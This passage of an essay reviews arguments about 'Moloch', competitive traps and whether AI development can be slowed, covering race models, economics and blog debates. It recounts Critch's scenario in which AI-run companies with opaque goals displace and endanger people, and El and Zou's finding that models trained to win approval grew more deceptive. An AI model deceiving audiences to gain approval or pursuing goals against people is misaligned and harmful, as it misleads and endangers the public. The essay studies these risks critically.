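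Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar pattern for a disaster that hits everyone. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, models two states that each choose to race or to pause. It has four parameters:

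- **The capability gap** is how far the leading state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at lower values the loser shares in the benefits.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is how far luck can outweigh capability and speed.

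A state that pauses and still wins has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance. The authors based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they say are quite uncertain.

Consider two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and a σ of 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. The formulas in the preprint give these payoffs:

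| What a state and its rival do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When the cost is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 4, it is a stag hunt, and each state does better to pause if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that the other will pause. When the cost is 10, each state does better to pause even if the other races.

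The cost *C* has two thresholds. Let *s* be the safety of racing (0.85), *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, and *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. A state will join a pause that its rival is keeping if *C* is at least *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1. It will pause while its rival races only if *C* is at least *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1. For the two equal states, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

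Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", according to where each state stands in relation to its thresholds:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, and neither gains by breaking off. This is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.
- **Preemption.** Both race. If both would break a mutual pause, it's a prisoner's dilemma. But both also race if only the laggard would break the pause and the leader would rather race than be overtaken.
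- **Trust.** Both would keep a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses anyway because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win, and the laggard sprints to catch up. This is neither game, because the two sides want different things.

The size of the lead can determine which world the states are in. With *C* at 2, they are in the Trust world if they are level. If the leader would win 75% of the time, both race, because the laggard wouldn't keep to a pause. If the leader would win 90% of the time, it pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The paper states that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck, but by its formulas this is true only of the leader. The laggard's temptation grows as it falls further behind. An agreement in the Subversion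 world would therefore have to change the laggard's incentives, since reassuring it about the leader would not stop it from racing.

Making the prize less one-sided helps. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because racing then gives less of an edge. At a σ of 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations somebody always builds it, even if both states pause. A pause in this model lasts until the technology is completely safe. If a real pause achieved less, states would have less reason to keep it.

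The preprint shows only that a pause can be in a state's interest. For that to hold in the equal case, a government would have to think the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. The authors argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023. These are decent evidence that people are worried, but little evidence of how a government would weigh that worry against losing to a rival.

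*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is. One way to get this result is to assume that a disaster is equally likely whoever builds the technology first. The expected harm is then the same whether a player races or pauses, so it cancels out of the decision. It doesn't cancel out in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a state that pauses and still wins is perfectly safe. A government's decision to race therefore depends a good deal on whether it believes its own restraint would lower the risk or only change who causes the disaster.

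### Competition among AI systems

All these models are about rivalry among developers. Another claim, closer to Alexander's fears about an economy of artificial minds, is that deployed AI systems will compete in ways that push human interests aside. Slowing development gives developers time for the precautions they skip in a race, but it would only postpone competition among AI systems unless people used the time to change the rules of that competition.

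Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told several stories of this kind in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers. The companies make so many cheap goods that nobody can easily prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. In the end the companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

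Critch then changes the details of the story but reaches the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, regulators demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and most of the stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and he catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person. Similarly, Critch argues, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might change very little, so people also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

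He counts developers' race to the bottom on safety as another process of this kind. But competition doesn't explain everything in his stories. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners could automate just as fully, trade in the same network and spend its profits on what the owners wanted. Critch's companies stop serving anyone because he also assumes that their real goals are opaque products of training, shaped by whatever made a business productive. That is a failure to give machines the right goals, which competition makes harder to notice and correct. The loss of air and water is different, because even a company that served its owners perfectly could pollute, as the fish farmers did.

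In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) doubts that competition strips away everything people value. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which tends to limit its success. Humans evolved through the same sort of competition, and they are capable of love and friendship. Millidge thinks such values spread because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and that anger helps by making people punish cheats.

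This reverses Alexander's account of spare resources. Millidge argues that weak competition mostly produces random drift and that competition itself produced much of human morality. Both could be right about different things, because cooperation is useful to a competitor and art on the rats' island was not.

Millidge lists conditions under which competition produces cooperative values:

- The competitors have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
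- They can gain from trade.
- They remember how others have behaved, and meet again.
- They can communicate well.
- Cheating is possible but can be kept in check.
- They can't calculate exactly when cheating would pay, and so rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

He is unsure whether AI systems would meet them. AIs might communicate better than people, remember more and even read each other's minds, which would help them cooperate. But a few could become far more powerful than the others. Some might be clever enough to work out the best moment to betray a partner, and would then have no use for rules. AIs might also merge, which could bring back a singleton.

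Even if the conditions held, people might not benefit. Under this argument, AIs would cooperate with anyone useful or dangerous to them, but people might become neither. Millidge comes close to this problem when he describes humans being left out because they can't communicate fast enough. He suggests connecting human brains to the AIs' networks, but admits that he has no good answers. He also proposes making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that these AIs can band together against those that don't.

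### An experiment named after Moloch

There is some experimental evidence that rewarding AI systems for winning people over can make them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

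For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters who each chose between them. El and Zou trained the first model to produce more messages like the one most characters preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the characters' reasons. El and Zou then tested the trained models on products, candidates and articles not used in training.

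With the second method, the Qwen model beat its untrained self 50.5% of the time in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems and flagged these shares of them:

| Problem | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
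| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten pairs of figures show a rise. The most striking number in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For instance, it lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

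"Disinformation" here means only numbers or quantitative claims that GPT-4o identified as absent from the source. The term covers a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78, but not a lie without a number in it.

The models' misbehavior also didn't consistently rise with their success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales hardly did, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation and populist language again rose by nearly a fifth, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

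Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test measured only how appealing the pitches were, not whether buyers would keep rewarding false claims if they could check the facts or return a disappointing product. The experiment also had no rival sellers responding to each other. A monopolist who wanted to sell more could train a model the same way, so the results are evidence about training for approval, which competition gives companies a reason to do.

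Slowing the development of more powerful AI would do little about this, because anyone can download the two models and each training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. Rules about how people use AI could do more. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini to write campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but they had no such problem with sales pitches or social media posts.

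## From 2014: the objection that the idea is too pessimistic

Since Alexander's essay appeared, critics have argued that if competition eliminated everything that didn't help a competitor win, the world would contain far less kindness, art and leisure than it does. They disagree about what protects these things. The answer matters for AI because some protections that work among neighbours or shopkeepers don't work among companies and governments racing to develop it.

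### People who are only mostly selfish

The blogger Artir wrote *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* on his blog Nintil at the end of 2015. He thinks Alexander assumes that people are 100% selfish, and that people who were only 95% selfish would avoid the coordination failure in most of Alexander's examples.

Artir starts with the country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks. At dinner, someone tells his family that the system makes no sense. The rules require them to kill him, but they love him and agree with him, so nobody does. They then talk to their friends, one at a time, until the system collapses. Artir admits that he has added families and friendships to a story that had none, but real societies have both. His solution also depends on nobody informing on anyone. If each conversation carried a 1% risk of betrayal, a rebel would have a 37% chance of getting through a hundred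 conversations without being betrayed.

Trust can work there because nobody wants the shocks, but the lake is a harder case. Suppose "95% selfish" means that a farmer minds another farmer losing a dollar as much as he minds losing 5 cents himself. Unplugging his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which bothers him about as much as losing $50, so he still unplugs it. He would leave it running only if he valued other people's money at about 30% of his own or more.

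A little altruism is more likely to change a decision when the harm to others is huge compared with the private gain. Someone who values others' welfare at 5% of their own will hold back once the harm exceeds 20 times the gain. The harm from an AI product that might kill everyone would far exceed that threshold, so a developer with that much altruism would hold back if it thought its own restraint would prevent the disaster. But a developer that cares about everyone can still race if it expects a less careful rival to take its place.

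Artir proposes a contract for the lake that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed it, after which a court can fine anyone who breaks it. Mike can no longer free-ride as he did under Alexander's pact. If he refuses to sign, the contract never takes effect, everyone pollutes and he earns nothing. Signing gets him $700 if the others sign and costs him nothing if they don't.

The contract is weak because it gives every owner a veto. A stubborn owner could demand money from each of the others, who would be better off paying anything under $700 than living with a dirty lake. He could hold out for nearly all of the lake's income. Artir replies that such payments only change who gets the money, and that the court could decide whether the owner had a right to pollute in the first place. But if several owners made such demands, they might never reach a deal. Artir also acknowledges that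 the contract needs a court, which companies in one country have and rival countries don't.

Artir offers evidence that people cooperate more than the theory predicts. Khadjavi and Lange ran the prisoner's dilemma with real prisoners in 2013, and many of them cooperated. Research on air pollution didn't find countries lowering their standards to attract factories, although a study of employment protection did find some racing to the bottom. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing frantically, but they merged when both grew afraid of a crash. Artir concedes that this story may be idealized. He also cites shrinking nuclear stockpiles and countries that live happily without an army, but world military spending has risen a good deal since 2015, which weakens this part of his case.

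Artir also argues that the essay mixes several different problems. In a dollar auction, for example, people bid for a banknote and the runner-up has to pay too, so bidders can end up paying more than the note is worth. They get caught because they don't see where the bidding leads, and a warning would save most of them. A farm subsidy isn't a trap if the farmers who lobbied for it want it. The distinction also applies to AI. A developer that races because it underestimates the danger might respond to evidence, while one that understands the danger but fears its rivals needs some assurance about them.

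He makes an exception for the two futures that worried Alexander most, a badly designed superintelligence and an economy of emulated minds, and doesn't claim to have a solution to either. Those dangers would come from machines that don't exist yet, but humans are deciding how fast to build them, so his evidence on human cooperation is still relevant to a slowdown.

Artir compares readers of the essay to existentialists, who believe that they will die in an absurd world and can't escape. Alexander had partly answered this in the essay, in reply to an earlier critic, Hurlock, who thought it hubris to want humans or their allies to rule the universe. Alexander replied that it was greater hubris to expect to escape the forces of competition, or to expect a wall to keep them out. He had hope because replacing those forces was "at least" something a person could work on, though he placed nearly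 all of that hope in one machine.

### What economists would do about the lake

Much of Artir's case is ordinary economics. Economists have studied externalities for about a century, and their standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm an act does to others. In the lake example, each farm without a filter would pay $999 a month.

Any fine above $299 would also get the filters running, but a tax equal to the harm lets a farm pollute when its filter would cost more than the damage it prevents. Suppose one farm has an odd layout and its filter would cost $1,500 a month. Its waste does only $1,000 of damage, so the owner would rather pay the tax, and the farmers as a group are better off if he does. The tax collector can set the tax without knowing what anyone's filter costs.

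The usual remedy for fisheries is a tradable quota. A regulator sets the total catch for the year and gives each boat a share, which its owner can use or sell. Crews then don't need to race each other to the fish. The shares also become more valuable if the stock grows, so owners gain from restraint. New Zealand and Iceland have managed much of their fishing this way for decades.

Alexander's real example was the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. The Canadian government had limited the catch, but it set the limits too high, partly because its scientists overestimated the number of fish. The collapse was therefore at least partly a failure of measurement, and a more powerful ruler with the same figures would have made the same mistake.

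The essay leaves these remedies out, so a reader could conclude that the only alternative to a trap is somebody in charge of everything. A tax on one harmful act requires much less power than that. Alexander could fairly reply that a tax still needs a collector and a quota still needs patrol boats, which is what he means by coordination with enforcement. Sometimes neighbours do the enforcing themselves, as at Port Lameron Harbor, where fishers treat eleven miles of coast as their own and defend it against outsiders. A commenter on Artir's post pointed out that this is coercion too.

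Both remedies are harder to apply to AI. A government could tax or fine the companies in its own territory, but nobody can collect a tax from both the United States and China. A regulator would also have to put a price on the harm, and nobody knows the expected damage from training a given model. And a company couldn't compensate the victims of a disaster that killed everyone. For the worst risks, a limit like the one on the total catch seems more practical than a price, though it could be wrong in the same way Canada's was.

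### Competition is rarely perfect

*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, answers Alexander's 14 examples one by one. He writes that people don't keep finding poison in their coffee, and that most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists have worked together to expose bad statistics in their own fields. He gives up on the example of Congress. His answer on education is that occasionally someone learns something, which he admits is a bit of a cop-out.

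The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, gives his explanation. In the textbook model of perfect competition, many sellers offer identical products, buyers know everything, and anyone can enter or leave the market freely. Prices fall until they just cover costs, and a seller who spends money on anything else goes out of business. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that perfect competition would destroy everything except the thing people compete over. Since much else survives, he concludes that real competition is imperfect. Munger (2025), in *We Must Abandon the Idea of "Perfect" Competition*, likewise argues that almost all interesting and important industries are far from the model.

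Even the sweatshop example fits the model poorly. A commenter on LessWrong noted that workers who could move freely between jobs would leave an employer who paid them badly. Something must be keeping them there, so the problem may be too little competition for workers.

Mowshowitz also thinks that extreme competition undermines itself. When people have to use everything they have to survive, they stop raising children, repairing roads and defending good customs. Then an unexpected shock causes the social order to collapse, and a new one replaces it. His example is the rise and fall of civilizations, which is suggestive but too broad to test.

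Like Artir, he makes an exception for AI. He says what has held Moloch off so far won't work against artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do more or less anything a person can. He also worries that a future with settled technology might have no more shocks.

A few companies lead the field in AI, and their products differ, so the market is far from perfect competition. By Mowshowitz's argument, these companies should have room for some caution. But a prisoner's dilemma needs only two players, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals alone can cut their precautions in half. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a good objection to the claim that competition will eventually eliminate everything people value, but a much weaker one to the claim that a particular pair of rivals will take too much risk.

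He also describes "super-perfect" competition, in which firms lose money and can't easily leave. Too many firms entered the market, each expecting to dominate it later. His examples are ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. AI development looks similar in some ways, since investors are paying now for a share of a market they expect to be enormous. If the comparison holds, AI developers may be unable to ease off even if there are only a few of them.

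Alexander moved partway toward Mowshowitz's view in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He took the word "slack" from Mowshowitz, used it to mean the absence of competition, and treated Moloch as its opposite. He now described slack and Moloch as complements, neither stronger than the other.

His main example is a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which have to evolve in order, and it is useless until all three are in place. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food. If that means 1% fewer surviving young per generation, the descendants of an animal with one part will have lost nearly two-thirds of their share of the population after 100 generations. They will probably die out before the next rare mutation arrives. Where food is plentiful, they can survive until the eye is complete, and then they outcompete everyone. Total competition can therefore prevent improvements that would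 eventually help a competitor win. Similarly, a university that frees its professors from the pressure to publish quickly by giving them tenure may do better than its rivals.

Safety research is a little like evolving an eye, because it takes resources now and may benefit the developer only much later. A developer needs slack to do it, which could come from a lead, a patient investor or an agreement with rivals. But the first animal with a complete eye gets the whole benefit, whereas avoiding a disaster benefits everyone, including rivals who did no safety research.

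### Moloch without anyone choosing

In posts from December 2025 to February 2026, Jonah Wilberg put the argument in terms of evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population, whether or not anyone understands why they succeed. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that this is the best model of what Alexander was describing. *Who is Moloch, Really?*, which announces the series, says people have missed this by concentrating on collective action problems. Wilberg's reading makes cancer cells a central case, whereas Artir had complained that they don't respond to incentives and so don't belong in Alexander's essay.

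The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 shows how this works. Suppose that 90% of a population always hold back, the rest always press on, and they meet at random. Those who hold back score 2.7 on average, and those who press on score 3.7. The gap is one point whatever the mix. If higher scorers leave more offspring or attract more imitators, holding back dies out and the population's average score drops from 2.8 to 1.

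Wilberg is hopeful because the model leaves out the fact that animals and people don't meet at random. They live near their relatives, choose their friends and avoid cheats. If each player meets their own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise, those who hold back do better whenever *r* is greater than one-third. Nobody has to design or manage this. Wilberg contrasts Moloch with "the Goddess of Everything Else", from a later story by Alexander in which competition gradually produces cooperation.

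A commenter objected that this doesn't help when everyone shares the benefit, as they do when someone refrains from building an AI that would kill everyone. The game's payoffs support the objection. A player who holds back loses 1 point and gives their partner 3. If those 3 points were spread over the whole population, players who pressed on would get the same share as those who held back and would always end up 1 point ahead of them, no matter who met whom. The commenter concluded that such cases need punishment, rewards or some bargain outside the game.

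Wilberg called this a fair point. He said network structure still seems to have some effect, though a weaker one, in games with many players, and that any effect counts against pure pessimism. His posts give good reasons to expect kindness to survive among people who can choose their company, but weaker reasons to expect restraint from AI developers, whose disasters would affect everyone.

### A god of missing technology

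In December 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue between two old friends called Carl and Allen. (Ginsberg dedicated "Howl" to his friend Carl Solomon.)

Carl says that an ancient Canaanite god is responsible for nearly all human suffering. Allen guesses Moloch, but Carl means Mot, the god of death and sterility, whose name he uses for missing technology. His examples are diseases that nobody can cure and the absence of flying cars and mile-high skyscrapers.

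Allen would like all those things too, but he finds it odd to blame one god for their absence. He says that nothing is holding technology back, and that lacking it is the normal state, which people have to work hard to escape. Where there is an obstacle, such as a regulator who stifles research, Allen would blame the regulator. Carl agrees and asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply equally to Moloch.

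One of Allen's answers is that coordination failures can be blatant, with everyone stuck in a situation that nobody wants. Carl replies that people hauled their crops for thousands of years before anyone invented the wheel, and that the Romans built toy steam engines without starting an industrial revolution. Allen points out that wheels aren't much use without good roads, or early steam engines without large coal mines. Carl concludes that missing technology can also be a trap.

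Allen then suggests that Moloch is also a state of mind. When enough people only pretend to cooperate, trust breaks down and their low expectations come true. Carl says that people who ridicule new ideas or lobby against inventions make society lose faith in progress in the same way. Finally, Allen says that people could just agree to act together, whereas they can't create a technology at will. Carl thinks the opposite is true, because people have been creating technologies for centuries but have found it extremely hard to make governments more competent or strangers more trusting.

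Allen gives in, but he wonders why Moloch still seems the more compelling idea. Carl blames Alexander's image of a garden with a single gardener, which makes coordination sound like putting one person in charge. He thinks coordination is much more complicated. People have to discover new concepts, as scientists do, and ideas such as democracy and free speech seemed very strange to most people in history. Carl thinks the limited liability company did as much as the steam engine to spread prosperity. People also have to work through many practical details, as engineers do, by building trust, drafting agreements and fixing them when they go wrong. And they have to stop anyone from hijacking the result, since fascists and communists both came to power by praising cooperation.

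Allen defends Moloch as a way to stop people from blaming each other. Carl agrees that this is progress, but says having an enemy to kill encourages people to look for a single decisive blow. He thinks discord is the default, and that people overcome it by slowly building better institutions. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but not as an explanation. He also dislikes the term "coordination failure", because it implies a line between enough coordination and too little. He compares this to calling every car that can't reach 80 miles an hour a failure of technology.

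Alexander saw Las Vegas as a perfect temple to Moloch. Carl sees thousands of employees there who do far more each day than they need to do to keep their jobs. He also notes that Las Vegas prevents most of the countless ways to take money from confused tourists in a desert.

Commenters on LessWrong found two problems with this. One noticed that "technology" at first covers things like wheels and vaccines, but later includes companies and constitutions. Carl's claim that technology is easier to improve than coordination makes sense only under the first meaning. The same commenter argued that coordination failures deserve special attention because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build. A society that coordinates well gets the inventions it wants and avoids unwanted ones. Another commenter observed that this applies even to the wheel, since somebody had to organize the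 roads.

The first commenter also separated two meanings of "coordination". A market coordinates the fish farmers in the sense that it shapes what they all do, but they still ruin the lake. Similarly, Las Vegas can be impressively organized without being good for anyone.

Carl's point about explanations is stronger. The term "coordination failure" does exclude some cases, because a better outcome has to be available, but which cases it excludes depends heavily on what counts as available. Clean water is available to the farmers only if somebody has invented filters and set up a court or some other way to enforce a deal. Calling the dirty lake Moloch's work obscures which of these is missing.

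A coordinated slowdown in AI also depends on inventions of this kind, such as a way for one country to check what another is doing with its computers. Ngo's dialogue gives some reason to think people could build them, but if discord is the default and institutions take decades to develop, it gives no reason to expect them to be ready in time.

### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

A more serious charge is that pessimism is self-fulfilling. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, applied this charge to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. They pointed to the spread of race language and to national plans, including China's aim of leading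 the world in AI. This is evidence that people were talking about a race and preparing to compete, but it doesn't show that the talk caused the preparations.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who claimed there was one might help to bring it about. If he was right about China, people were exaggerating the race. To show that the exaggeration sped anyone up, he would also need examples of a government or company changing its plans because of it.

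One well-known precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the supposed gap added to the pressure for a large American build-up.

Mowshowitz describes a similar mechanism in *Perfect Competition*. He thinks expecting ruthless competition often does more harm than the competition itself. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, in which each player stops cooperating early because they expect the other to do the same.

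Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a player should hold back if they think there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. A player who puts the chance at 70% holds back, but if a speech about an unstoppable race lowers their estimate to 60%, they press on, even though nothing about the other player has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would press on whatever they believed about the other player. Anyone who blames the race on talk is therefore assuming that at least some developers would hold back if they trusted the others to do the same.

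Warnings about Moloch can also make a pause more likely, because they describe how bad the outcome would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a higher cost of uncontrolled superintelligence can turn a prisoner's dilemma between two equal states into a stag hunt. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore make a pause possible. But writers who use the word "Moloch" often also argue that rivals will never stop, and convincing governments of that makes a pause less likely.

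Describing a trap doesn't commit anyone to despair. If each fish farmer gains $299 by unplugging his filter, a fine of more than $299 would remove the incentive. To despair, one must also believe that nobody will ever be able to impose such a fine. Alexander came close to saying this about human institutions in general, but it doesn't follow from his examples, several of which describe problems that governments have dealt with elsewhere.

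Some of those who call the AI race unstoppable benefit when others believe it. A company that plans to continue regardless looks less culpable if people think someone else would have done the same. Its claim that rivals would refuse to slow down is therefore poor evidence that they would. Better evidence would be a rival that rejected a pause even after being given a workable way to check that others were complying.

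## 2022 to 2025: one premise used for and against slowing AI

People who want a coordinated slowdown in AI and people who think a slowdown would backfire often make the same claim, that a developer who slows down alone only lets somebody else build advanced AI first. Between 2022 and 2025, writers who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous argued about what this claim implies.

### Two arguments that start the same way

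The case for binding everyone goes like this:

1. If one developer slows down alone, reckless developers overtake it and build the same dangerous thing.
2. Powerful AI would be very dangerous even if the most careful developer built it.
3. Developers, or their governments, can reach an agreement that they can check and enforce.
4. They should therefore all slow down together.

The case for staying in front goes like this:

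1. If one developer slows down alone, reckless developers overtake it and build the same dangerous thing.
2. Powerful AI would be much less dangerous if a careful developer built it.
3. Nobody can get the reckless developers into an agreement in time.
4. Careful developers should therefore keep their lead.

The shared premise supports neither conclusion without the two premises below it. To see how those two interact, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if a reckless company wins and 5% if everyone slows down together. A careful company has the lead, but if it stops to seek an agreement and doesn't get one, the reckless company wins. If the careful company's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, stopping lowers the risk only if an agreement is more than 80% likely. If its AI would carry a 25% risk, the threshold falls to 20%. Two people can therefore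 agree on how likely an agreement is and still want opposite policies, because one of them trusts the careful company more.

The example also assumes that a company can't seek an agreement without giving up its lead. If it can negotiate while it keeps working, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

### Alexander's case against a fight with the AI companies

In August 2022, eight years after *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. His conclusion was close to the case for staying in front. The title comes from an analogy in which oil companies and Greenpeace belong to one happy community and go to the same parties. Alexander said AI safety worked like that, since two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading AI companies. Readers kept asking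 him why people who feared AI didn't campaign against those companies, as environmentalists do against oil firms.

He answered that a shaming campaign does most harm to the companies most responsive to it, which he then thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. He asked whether his readers would rather see OpenAI build a superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build one in 2044. American regulation could slow both companies but wouldn't affect China, so he added a third option, in which China builds one in 2048.

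Alexander admitted that he made up the dates and that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. The length of the delay matters a lot. Suppose Facebook's AI would be twice as likely as OpenAI's to cause a catastrophe if both appeared in the same year. Four extra years of research would offset that only if the research cut the risk by about 16% a year. Over thirty extra years, a cut of 2.3% a year would be enough.

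He also worried that a campaign to slow AI could alienate allies. The AI companies paid for safety research and let safety researchers study their newest models. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or mildly positive about safety, and a campaign might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander didn't rule out an agreement. He would even have accepted a law that allowed only three big companies to do advanced AI research, and made them do it slowly, although as "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea. When he told people who worked on AI policy that a deal with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than working out how to make a superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

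Alexander's own account of how the AI companies began complicates the case for staying in front. DeepMind's founders may have hoped to gather the best researchers in one place so that nobody would have to race. OpenAI's founders then announced that they wanted to protect the world from AI, and Alexander thinks this probably started a race with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a more careful alternative. Each group could believe that careful people should lead, but each new company added a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can make a disaster more likely. A newcomer that is more careful than the others might lower the risk instead, but any newcomer can claim to be more careful.

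### Grace's cases of restraint

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Alexander and others four months later in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She accused people in AI safety of a double standard. For about fifteen years they had been willing to try designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but they dismissed the idea of getting people to hold off building a dangerous one because it would mean coordinating too many people. She wasn't sure that any particular slowdown was a good idea, but she guessed that some probably were and wanted people to think about it before giving up.

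Many people assume that if a technology is valuable, somebody will build it. Grace listed technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons even though they looked valuable:

- **Vaccines against strep A.** The American drug regulator banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- **Nuclear power and fracking.** Public fear and regulation have held back both.
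- **Recombinant DNA.** The scientists who first combined genes from different organisms agreed to a moratorium, then drew up guidelines that ruled out certain experiments.
- **Human cloning and gene editing.** Hardly any country pursues either, although the countries never made an explicit agreement about it. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities put him in prison.
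- **Geoengineering.** Researchers have done much less than they could to develop ways of cooling the planet.

She also argued that the economic incentive to develop an invention is often weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

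The list is good evidence against the idea that people build everything they profitably could, but it is less informative about races. A regulator that holds up a vaccine doesn't leave its country open to defeat by a rival that approves one. A country that edited embryos would wait decades for the children to grow up and make it more competitive. Weapons are a closer match, and Grace includes nuclear, biological and chemical ones, but she adds that some of them may not be useful. The 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program to make them after signing it.

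Fleming's mould is a poor guide to AI today because nobody was investing in it, whereas investors are now putting large sums into AI.

### Coordination without a treaty

Grace thinks the word "coordination" makes people imagine a world government, or a treaty that every country is tempted to break. She counts it as coordination that almost everyone in the world avoids eating sand, which happens because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill the builder too, she argues, spreading accurate information about the danger might be enough to keep people from building it.

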